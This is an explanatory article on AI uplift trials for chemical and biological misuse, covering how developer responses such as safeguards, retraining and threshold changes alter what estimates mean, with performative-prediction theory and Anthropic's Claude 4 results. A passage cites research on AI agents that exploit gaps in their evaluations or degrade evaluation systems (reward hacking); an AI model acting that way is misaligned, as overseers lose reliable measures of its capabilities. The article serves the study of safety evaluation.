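# Stability of AI uplift estimates when developers respond to evaluation results

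## What does an uplift trial measure, and how do developers act on the result?

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI model. The difference is called uplift. In AI safety, the task is usually harmful, or a harmless stand-in for a harmful task, such as drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. AI companies use these trials, along with cheaper tests, to decide what protections a model needs before release, and policymakers increasingly rely on the results.

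The decisions then change what the trial measured. A company that finds a worrying amount of uplift may block certain requests, retrain the model or limit who can use it, and it eventually releases a successor, but the published figure stays the same. Whether that figure still describes anything people can use depends first on what it described at the time of the trial.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods for testing whether a model could help someone misuse it. In automated assessments the model answers questions or works through multi-step tasks alone. Expert red-teamers probe it by hand for dangerous output. Uplift trials put people in front of it and compare them with people who do without. Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover a lot of ground, but they capture poorly the back-and-forth between a person and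 a chatbot. Red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that by itself it gives no stable basis for judging whether non-experts as a group do better with a model than without one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

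### Two groups and a number

Uplift trials use a method from medicine, the randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign each one to a treatment group, which gets the model, or a control group, which uses ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to the model, so a gap in scores too large to attribute to chance is evidence that access caused it.

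OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from 2024, is an early example. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned the people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, which means chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size.

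Suppose that 200 novices take part in a trial, 100 in each group, and that 20 people in the control group and 50 in the assisted group succeed. Uplift can be expressed as a difference, 50% minus 20%, or 30 percentage points. It can also be expressed as a ratio, 50% divided by 20%, which means that people with the model succeed 2.5 times as often. Another 200 novices would produce somewhat different counts, and a confidence interval expresses this variation. By the usual formulas, the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43 points for the difference and from about 1.6 to 3.9 for the ratio. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval accounts for chance differences among participants but not for changes to the model.

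On a harder task, 2 people in 100 might succeed alone and 5 in 100 with the model. The ratio is still 2.5, but the difference falls to 3 percentage points. One more success in the control group would lower the ratio to 1.7, one fewer would raise it to 5, and with no control successes the ratio would be undefined. In the easier version, one success more or less in the control group moves the ratio only between 2.4 and 2.6. The 95% interval for the ratio now widens to between about 0.5, which would mean the model halves people's chances of success, and more than 12.

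This is close to the usual case, because novices nearly always fail at the tasks that cause the most worry. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports on a randomized laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit, with 153 participants who had minimal experience in biology. Four people with AI assistance completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, the ratio is 0.8, and two more successes in the AI group would have made it 1.2, so it helps to have the raw scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, as well as the uplift ratio and its confidence interval.

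A task can also be too easy to reveal uplift. If most people succeed without AI, it has little room to improve their results, and a finding of no uplift is weak evidence about harder tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which people carried out basic laboratory work, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but it had just eight participants and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI also mostly succeeded. The paper recommends deriving the task from an explicit account of the feared harm and then making it harder, for instance with a time limit.

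### The estimand, and four claims that lean on it

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers define it before collecting data by naming the population, treatment, comparison and outcome, because they could otherwise switch to a different quantity after seeing the results. For an uplift trial, a full specification covers the model version, its safeguards, the users, the task, what the control group had instead, and the date.

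Even with the same model and the same kind of participant, changing the task can reverse the sign of an uplift estimate. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write attack plans, on paper only, in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. One group used only public tools, another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The design therefore measures uplift both in making a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one. In at least one domain, both estimates were statistically significant, but they had opposite signs.

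A trial can estimate the effect of offering people a model or the effect on those who use it. If a fifth of the treatment group never opens the chatbot, the two figures will differ, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting them separately. It also suggests checking that a claim is well scoped by fitting it into a single sentence that specifies each part of the estimand. For the invented trial, the sentence might read, "Among first-year biology students, assignment in March to version 1 of the model, with refusals removed, raised success at the planning task by 30 points (95% interval 17 to 43) compared with internet search, and any broader claim needs more evidence."

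People seldom repeat a result in that form. They use one number to support claims about the version tested, the version released, its successor and real-world risk, and each claim needs evidence that the others do not.

In Anthropic's trial of its Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with the help of Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. Of the four claims, the trial directly supports only the one about the version tested.

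Anthropic released the model with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, automated filters that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic deliberately removed the safeguards for the trial to assess the most the model could do, so the result estimates uplift from an unprotected model. The trial did not measure deployed uplift, meaning what people get from the system as released. Readers can tell which kind of uplift was measured only if the developer says what it tested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard written for question benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test.

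An uplift estimate for one model can easily be wrong for its successor. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. That result would have been a poor guide to the models of mid-2025. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, which is probably right, though the two trials may also have differed in their participants and grading.

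A written plan stands in for real-world risk, which is harder to measure. Anthropic describes text-based trials as imperfect proxies, because a real attempt also depends on practical skill, access to materials and the person's persistence. Even a perfect estimate for the released model would not account for these factors.

### What developers do next

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability above which the company promises additional protections. A developer can add these protections without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic added its Level 3 protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out meaningful help to people with a basic scientific education. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025, and that test results, chiefly from a set of virology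 troubleshooting questions, influenced those decisions.

A developer response is any change a developer makes to the model, its safeguards, its access rules or the evaluation because of a measured result. Each kind of change affects a different part of the estimand.

| Action | Example | What it changes in the estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around the same model | Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | The safeguards; the underlying model stays the same |
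| Changes to the model itself | Amazon's added training data | The model version |
| Restricted access | Anthropic's plans for its Mythos model | The users |
| Delayed release | A launch postponed by six months (invented) | The date, and with it the tools available for comparison |
| A revised threshold | A limit raised from 25 to 40 points (invented) | Nothing; only the verdict changes |
| A revised test | New scenarios or a new scoring guide (invented) | The task and the outcome |

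Amazon's case is the most complete of these. Before the study, Gupta and colleagues decided to count uplift as material only if the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and spanned at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological domain met both criteria. Amazon then expanded the model's core training with adversarial data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified, and updated its content moderation. In a follow-up test using the same framework, the altered model fell below the thresholds.

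The original radiological estimate describes a model that Amazon says it did not release in that form. The estimate was accurate enough to prompt changes that made it obsolete. The retest measures something different because both the model and the filters around it have changed, and an outsider cannot tell from a pass which change was responsible. That matters if someone later switches off the filters or finds a way around them.

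Restricting access changes who can use a model but may leave its capabilities unchanged. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* mentions Anthropic's plans for restricted access to a model, Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. That restriction may not have followed from an uplift trial, but it illustrates how restricting access can affect whom a trial represents. If a developer tests a model with novices and then admits only vetted organisations, few of the actual users will resemble the trial's participants. The trial's estimate may still be a good guide to what would happen if the model leaked.

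Unlike the other responses, revising a threshold doesn't change the estimate, only what follows from it. An uplift of 30 points exceeds a limit of 25 but not a limit of 40. Gupta and colleagues expect their own threshold values, scoring guides and scenarios to need recalibration as models generally become more capable. There are legitimate reasons to recalibrate, but "below the threshold" may then refer to different amounts of uplift from one year to the next.

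### Validity, and a treatment that should hold still

Researchers classify the ways a trial can mislead by the kind of validity affected. Construct validity is about whether the study's components represent what they are meant to, such as whether a graded plan reflects the ability to cause harm, or whether "the model" in the trial is the one people have in mind. Internal validity is about cause and effect within the study, and it suffers if the control group secretly uses a chatbot. External validity is about whether a sound result applies to other people, settings and times. Most developer responses come after the trial has ended, so they leave its internal validity intact but threaten its external validity, on which claims about the released version and the successor depend.

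Changing a model while a trial is running can violate an assumption of the method. In the standard theory, each participant has two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment, Y(1), and the result without it, Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these for any person, so they compare the two groups to estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0). This assumes that the treatment is the same for everyone who receives it, which is reasonable for a drug from a single factory batch. But a model served over the internet can change overnight. Each participant then has two potential outcomes with the treatment, Y(1*a*) and Y(1*b*), one for each version of the model, and there is no single Y(1) for the trial to estimate.

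*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how this works in practice, based on interviews with 16 people who had experience running such trials. The researchers approached 53 people and held the interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes, in July and August 2025. Two annotators independently coded every transcript, and the researchers grouped the codes into themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials that compared participants who had access to a language model with a control group. Six studies concerned biology, and seven concerned worst-case misuse in some way. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

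In interviews, Paskov and colleagues repeatedly heard that the assumptions of causal inference are hard to reconcile with studying AI uplift, because models, users' skills and the available alternatives all change while researchers try to measure one of them. One interviewee complained that people don't separate how well they can use an AI for a task today from how well they would do a few years after launch, once they had learned to use it better. Trials measure current performance, while safety decisions usually depend on performance in later years. Another interviewee pointed out that researchers can't rerun a trial like a static benchmark when a reviewer asks about a newer model, since each run needs new participants.

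An expert at an independent research institution, identified in the study as Expert N, described how model behavior changed after the team began designing its experiment. At first, the publicly available models could run code and install software tools. By the time of the interview, the team was getting many more refusals from a model with the same name and no longer had access to the earlier snapshot. Expert N concluded that a three-month study under such conditions, with researchers unaware of the updates, would be comparing "apples and oranges".

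This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the developer was reacting to an evaluation. It does show that a model can change while its name stays the same. The interview study as a whole establishes that researchers run into these problems, but not how often. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, which is unfortunate because the companies are the ones that know when a model has changed.

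### When the model changes halfway through

An update during a trial does not always spoil the comparison. Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach all participants equally from those that reach them unevenly.

The invented trial could instead run for three months, with 50 assisted and 50 control participants in each half. At the midpoint, the developer makes the model refuse more. In the assisted group, 25 people succeed before the update and 15 after it, while 10 people in the control group succeed in each half. The totals are 40 in 100 against 20 in 100, an uplift of 20 points. The comparison is fair because participants were randomly assigned and both groups took part over the same period, but the estimand is now the effect of access to a changing service over those three months. The uplift was 30 points before the update and 10 points after it. An estimate of 20 points is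 therefore reasonable for someone who wants to know about the product as people experienced it during the trial, but it is twice the correct figure for someone deciding about the current version.

Suppose instead that the developer sends the update to free accounts first and to paying customers some weeks later, and that participants use their own accounts. During those weeks, the version a participant uses depends on whether they pay, and paying customers may well be more practised. If they are, a researcher who splits the assisted group by version and compares each part with the whole control group will attribute to the old version some successes that are due to its users' skill. This weakens internal validity, and adding participants does not help, because the same pattern will hold among them. If the researcher does not know about the staggered update, the overall average is also hard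 to interpret, because it blends the two versions in unknown proportions.

The longer a study runs, the more likely the model is to be updated partway through. This will rarely happen during a one-afternoon laboratory session, but it may often happen in studies that last weeks or months, which more closely resemble real projects. Researchers can avoid the problem if the developer provides a fixed snapshot of the model.

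Even an update that reaches every participant at once can bias the result if it causes some of them to drop out. Suppose that after the midpoint, 20 of the 50 assisted participants quit because of refusals, and 15 of the 30 who stay succeed. An analyst who counts only those who finished finds a success rate of 50%, the same as before the update, and concludes that nothing changed. Counting all 50 participants randomly assigned to the model, including those who quit, gives the correct rate of 30%.

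## When does acting on an estimate make it wrong?

An uplift estimate can be right about the model tested but wrong as a forecast if the developer acts on it. Suppose a test in March finds an uplift of 30 points, and someone uses that figure as the forecast for September. If the developer adds safeguards in April because of that result, and they reduce the uplift, the forecast will be too high.

Machine learning researchers call a forecast performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that act on the world instead of describing it. The theory grew out of cases such as lending and traffic prediction and wasn't designed for uplift trials, but it gives exact conditions under which an estimate stays accurate after people react to it. Uplift trials fail to meet several of these conditions.

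### Predictions that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts with a bank that predicts loan defaults. If the bank thinks an applicant is risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, it gets a different model, sets different rates and changes the defaults again.

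Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the predictions. They write θ for the parameters of the predictive model, the numbers that determine what it predicts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on those predictions. The rule that gives a D(θ) for every θ is the distribution map. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a single case Z, and the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

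PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it predicts the data produced by its own deployment at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 72%, and a new forecast of 72% raises it to 72.2%. The process settles just above that at the stable forecast, which equals the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast under squared-error loss is 75%, although the coin then lands heads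 only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the expected loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

A truthful uplift estimate needs to be stable, but stability guarantees nothing else. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for reducing performative risk directly. Performative risk measures only prediction error, so even a perfectly stable estimate may describe a level of uplift that nobody would accept.

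Perdomo and colleagues' main result says when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. It depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they bring about differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure of difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by how far it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other.
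- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change as the parameters or the data change.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss function. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so the data pin that model down firmly.

Retraining two different models, each on the data it brings about, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. With β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.25, for example, the distance at least halves each round. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge.

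One of their counterexamples resembles a capability threshold. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A forecast of 1 therefore produces 0, a forecast of 0 produces 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. A developer who applied full protections after every trial result above a limit, and removed them after every result below it, could produce the same cycle, and then no figure it published would stay correct.

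### A moving capability, few rounds and a discretionary response

Uplift trials have the same basic feedback loop as the bank, because each response to an estimate changes what the next trial will measure. An estimate would be performatively stable if it were still right after the developer, its users and everyone else had responded to it.

The theory also assumes that the distribution map never changes. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. This is implausible for uplift. A published result of 30 points would have different consequences in 2026 than in 2024, because in 2026 the developer would have much stronger models to release next. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a later extension in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the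 prediction. This suits uplift better, since safeguards and capabilities both accumulate, but the rule connecting one distribution to the next still has to stay the same.

Convergence also takes time. In simulations by Gao, Wen and colleagues (described below), full retraining took 6 to 55 rounds before the distance to the stable point was negligible. Uplift trials need new participants every time, so a developer will probably complete a handful at most before the product line, the threat or the test itself changes.

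Developers also choose how to respond to an uplift estimate, so there may be no fixed sensitivity ε to measure. A safety team that sees a result of 30 points might add classifiers, delay the launch or revise the threshold, and next year, under different managers, it might do something else. By contrast, thousands of drivers react to a congestion warning in a fairly regular way, so a researcher can estimate how sensitive traffic is to the forecast.

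Researchers could in principle test whether results influence later outcomes by randomizing the results. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose doing this for predictions in general, by assigning yes-or-no predictions to cases at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. By their formula for the simplest setting, detecting a reaction that lowers the outcome rate from 30% to 20% takes at least about 144 cases per group, and detecting a drop from 30% to 25% takes about 613. With those sample sizes, the chance of detection is still only about one in two. Here each case would be a developer receiving a trial result. There are not enough developers for such an experiment, and nobody will run one that involves giving false safety findings to hundreds of companies.

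### A feedback model with invented numbers

A small model makes the loop easier to follow. It is an illustration, and no developer follows a rule this tidy. Let u(t) be the true uplift from the released system in round t, in percentage points, and let m(t) be the uplift that the trial measures. In the next round,

u(t+1) = u(t) + g − k(m(t) − τ)

Here g is capability growth, the uplift the next version would add if the developer did nothing. The tolerated uplift is τ (tau). The response strength, k, is the number of points of uplift the developer removes for each measured point above τ. With k = 0.5, a result 20 points above τ leads to safeguards that remove 10 points.

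If the trial is perfect, m(t) = u(t). At the resting point, uplift is the same in every round, so growth and response must cancel: g = k(u − τ). Solving for u gives a resting point of τ + g/k.

Subtracting the resting point from both sides of the equation shows that each round multiplies uplift's distance from that point by 1 − k. Uplift therefore converges to the resting point when k is between 0 and 2, because 1 − k is then between −1 and 1. It approaches steadily if k is between 0 and 1, but overshoots and swings back if k is between 1 and 2.

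With τ = 10, g = 6, k = 0.5 and a start of 30, uplift falls from 30 to 26, 24 and 23, approaching 22. It stays above the 10 points the developer tolerates because the developer responds only to uplift it has already measured, while capability keeps growing. To settle at 10, the developer would have to remove another 6 points each round to offset the growth expected in the next version.

An estimate of 22 would be performatively stable here. The first estimate, 30, is 4 points too high after one round and 8 points too high in the end. If uplift starts at 12 instead, it rises to 17 and then 19.5, so the original estimate is 5 points too low after one round and 7.5 after two. A result of 12 is only 2 points over the limit, so the response is smaller than the growth. In this model, an old estimate overstates the next round's uplift only if the response, k(m − τ), is larger than the growth, g,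 which with these numbers requires a result above 22. A reassuring result is the most likely to become an underestimate because it prompts little action.

Real trials are noisy. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ (sigma). The developer responds to the error as if it were real, so a result that is 10 points too high leads it to remove 5 points too many when k = 0.5. Let V be the variance of true uplift around its resting point. Each round keeps (1 − k)² of the old variance and adds k²σ² from the new trial:

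V(t+1) = (1 − k)²V(t) + k²σ²

The variance eventually stops changing. Setting V(t+1) equal to V(t) gives V = kσ²/(2 − k). The table shows the results for several response strengths, with σ = 10 and the other numbers as before.

| Response strength k | Noise-free uplift from a start of 30 | Resting point | Long-run standard deviation with noisy trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30, 31, 31.8, 32.3 | 34 | 3.8 |
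| 0.5 | 30, 26, 24, 23 | 22 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 30, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 30, 6, 18, 12 | 14 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 30, −4, 30, −4 | Never reached | Grows without limit |

A stronger response lowers average uplift but makes it vary more, because the developer is reacting to errors in its own trials. At k = 1.5 the average is 14, but uplift will often be above 30 or below zero. Larger trials reduce this variation by reducing σ. In the model, the developer also loosens safeguards after a low result, which a cautious company might refuse to do. If the company only tightened them, a run of high results produced by chance would push uplift down, and low results would never push it back up.

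### Errors that pass from one round to the next

The variance formula is a one-dimensional analogue of a result by Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derives confidence intervals for a series of estimates, each of which changes the data behind the next. They show that the variance of a new estimate includes both the usual sampling variance of the current round and variance from earlier rounds, which arises because an error in the last estimate changed the world that the new data describe.

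Gao and colleagues simulated a lending market in which high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. A conventional 95% confidence interval from the first round contained its intended target, the best model for the data at that time, in about 95% of repetitions. It contained the stable value, the one that would hold after everyone had reacted, in only 82% of repetitions when feedback was mild and 4% when it was strong. The gap between 82% and 4% partly reflects sample size, because the simulations with strong feedback used 10,000 observations per round instead of 2,000, and a narrower interval around the wrong value misses more often. Adding participants to an uplift trial likewise gives a more precise estimate for the model tested, but does not account for how developers respond to the result.

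Retraining for many rounds did not fully solve the problem either. After 20 rounds with strong feedback, intervals that ignored inherited error contained the current round's target 89% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that accounted for that error. With mild feedback, accounting for it made hardly any difference.

This correction would be difficult to apply to uplift trials. Gao and colleagues' method requires researchers to deploy several slightly different versions of an estimate and compare the data that follow, unless they already know how an estimate affects later data. The method also requires large samples in every round, which few uplift trials have.

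Rodemann and colleagues address the same difficulty by considering the size of the reaction. They use records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded respect. The records contain no predictions, so the researchers treat these changes as if an employment office had caused them by assigning people to training based on predicted risk. They then calculate a limit on how much worse the retrained model could do on the whole population than on the sample. The limit is about 0.30 on their loss scale, with 0.01 from ordinary sampling error and 0.29 from the reaction. This is a worst case under very general assumptions, and the actual gap may be much smaller. But because so little of the limit comes from sampling error, a larger sample would hardly lower it.

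### A high result tends to fall anyway

Regression to the mean can make a retest give a lower figure even if the developer's response had no effect. An unusually high or low result from a noisy measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Luck pushed high results upwards, on average, and it does not carry over to the next trial.

Imagine a class of similar models whose true uplift follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5. The trial has a standard error of 10 points, so its noise is larger than the real differences between models. One model gets a result of 30. The expected true uplift is the class mean plus a fraction of the distance between the result and that mean. The fraction is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences:

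10 + [5² / (5² + 10²)] × (30 − 10) = 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14

The expected result of a second trial of the same model is therefore 14, and the chance of a result below 30 is about 93%. If the developer had added a useless filter between the trials, the filter would appear, on average, to have removed 16 points. A trial with 16 times as many participants would have a standard error of 2.5, and a result of 30 would then imply an expected true value of 26.

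Regression to the mean and the developer's response can occur together. Suppose the expected true uplift is 14 in the feedback model, with τ = 10, g = 6 and k = 0.5. The developer sees an estimate of 30 and removes 10 points, the next version adds 6, and true uplift ends at 10. If the second trial is right on average, reported uplift falls by 20 points, from 30 to 10, while true uplift falls by only 4. The other 16 points of the drop occur because the first trial overestimated uplift by chance.

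Regression to the mean distorts estimates most when developers retest only the results that alarmed them. It may explain part of the fall in Amazon's radiological result, described earlier, because an unusually high result is more likely than the others to have been inflated by chance. Estimating that part would require the standard errors and some idea of how much true uplift varies between domains.

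The estimate of 30 was probably much too high, but the developer may still have been right to act on it. With these numbers, the probability that true uplift exceeds the tolerated 10 points is about 81%, so the concern was probably justified.

### Lucas, Goodhart and Campbell

People worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. Rodemann and colleagues trace the idea to work by Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as long as, roughly, a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the reaction. A hard threshold, where one more point triggers a set of protections, violates that condition.

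The best-known version in economics is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy and the relationships change with it. The feedback model contains a simple example. At the resting point, capability adds 6 points of uplift each round and the developer's safeguards remove 6, so trial after trial gives 22 points. An analyst with only those results might wrongly conclude that the models have stopped becoming more dangerous. The results stay flat only while the developer keeps strengthening its safeguards. If it stops, uplift will rise by 6 points a round.

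In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a related observation about monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The law applies most directly to proxies. A question benchmark may track uplift well until a developer starts training the model with the benchmark as a target. The score can then fall while uplift stays the same.

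Campbell's law, stated by the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is on the people who produce it to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. A company that must postpone a launch if uplift exceeds 25 points has a reason to prefer impatient participants, a well-equipped control group and a short time limit. Each choice might be defensible by itself, but all of them would lower the estimate without making anyone safer.

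In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the names of Goodhart's and Campbell's laws to AI agents. An agent in the "Goodhart regime" exploits gaps in its evaluation, while one in the "Campbell regime" degrades the evaluation system itself. They conjecture that sufficiently capable agents move from the first to the second. The labels fit the original laws only loosely, since Goodhart and Campbell were describing institutions. The institutional versions matter more for uplift trials because the developer decides what to measure and how to respond.

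### Risk scores that look wrong because doctors acted

The closest parallel is in medicine. Doctors often use a risk score to prevent the outcome it predicts, which makes the prediction wrong if they succeed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the general point that a timely prediction that someone may develop a condition is useful because it helps to prevent the condition.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how acting on a good model's predictions can make the model look inaccurate. A score predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the drop doesn't happen. When someone later compares the predictions with outcomes, high-risk patients have done better than predicted, so the score appears to overestimate risk. *There is no such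 thing as a validated prediction model* makes the same point about prognostic models in general. Researchers build these models on data from patients whose doctors did not have them, so using a model successfully may make its predictions inaccurate.

Suppose a hospital's risk score correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of an unplanned return within 30 days if they get no extra care. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for all of them, and 20 come back. The score was right about the patients' risk when the doctors saw it, but comparing 60% with 20% would make it look three times too pessimistic.

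Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of score in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. They explain that if doctors tend to treat the patients it flags, the share of flagged patients who return will understate the score's accuracy, and the share of unflagged patients who stay well will overstate it. They recommend monitoring a causal quantity instead, such as how often flagged patients would return if all of them received the same specified care. In the previous section's terms, such a quantity is an estimand that fixes the response. Randomly assigning follow-up is one way to get data for it.

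The misunderstanding becomes dangerous if someone acts on it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an example with three periods. In the first, there is no alarm, and about half of all cases end badly. In the second, an alarm trained on those cases identifies the people at high risk, staff intervene, and bad outcomes become much rarer. The operators then retrain the alarm on data from the second period. In the third, the retrained alarm underestimates the risk for the people the old one protected and stops flagging them, so bad outcomes rise again.

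A developer could make the same mistake with uplift. After a trial shows alarming uplift, it adds safeguards, tests the system with them in place, finds little uplift and concludes that the safeguards are unnecessary.

### What a lower second result can mean

Boeken and colleagues argue that the alarm ought to predict the risk people would face if no alarm system were in use, which they call the baseline predictor. An uplift warning is usually a similar claim about what people could do with the model if the developer left it unchanged. In potential-outcomes notation, the warning concerns U(0), the uplift without a developer response, while a trial of the altered system estimates U(1), the uplift with one. If a trial before the response gave 30 points and one after it gives 8, both estimates may be correct.

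The second trial alone cannot show whether the first estimate was correct. Boeken and colleagues show that data collected while an alarm is in use do not reveal the baseline risk unless researchers can randomize the alarm's use or make further assumptions, for instance about other variables measured both with and without it. A trial of the altered model has the same limitation. A second result of 8 could mean that the response removed 22 points from a true value of 30, or that the true value was 14 all along and the response removed 6.

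Testing the original version again in the second trial would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided the participants, task and grading stay the same. If it scores near 30 again while the altered version scores 8, the warning was sound and the response worked. If both score near 8, the first estimate was probably too high and the response probably accounts for little of the drop.

The same reasoning applies when the second result has not fallen. In the feedback model, a developer at the resting point gets 22 points twice in a row. The second result would have been 28 without the developer's safeguards, so the unchanged result does not mean that they achieve nothing.

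## What did one developer's repeated trials show from model to model?

Anthropic has run uplift trials on several successive Claude models and published its decisions along with the results. The trials used models without safeguards, so the safeguards Anthropic added after one trial could not lower the result of the next. But its decisions did change which trials it ran and how it interpreted them. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the task, the participants, the time limit, the threshold and the company's safety policy all changed, and only a few of the results are directly comparable.

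### The planning trial behind the Level 3 protections

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 details the weapons-planning trial described in the first section. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards.) The trial had a control group and one group for each model, with 8 to 10 people in each. Participants could use any software they liked but got no advice on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

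The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

By Anthropic's criteria, an uplift of 5 times or more, or a raw gain of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for Level 3 protections and added them as a precaution. Sonnet 4 got the weaker Level 2 protections.

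The precaution makes sense because the trial was small. Anthropic's description of the trial doesn't define the ± figures, and the uncertainty in the ratio depends on their meaning. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for Opus 4 runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are already 95% intervals, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, from 0.8 to 7.6. All three ranges include 2.8.

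The same calculation gives less support to the decision about Sonnet 4. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, its ratio could be as high as 3.0, so the trial alone would not have ruled out an uplift above the limit. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model, which would make the estimate too low.

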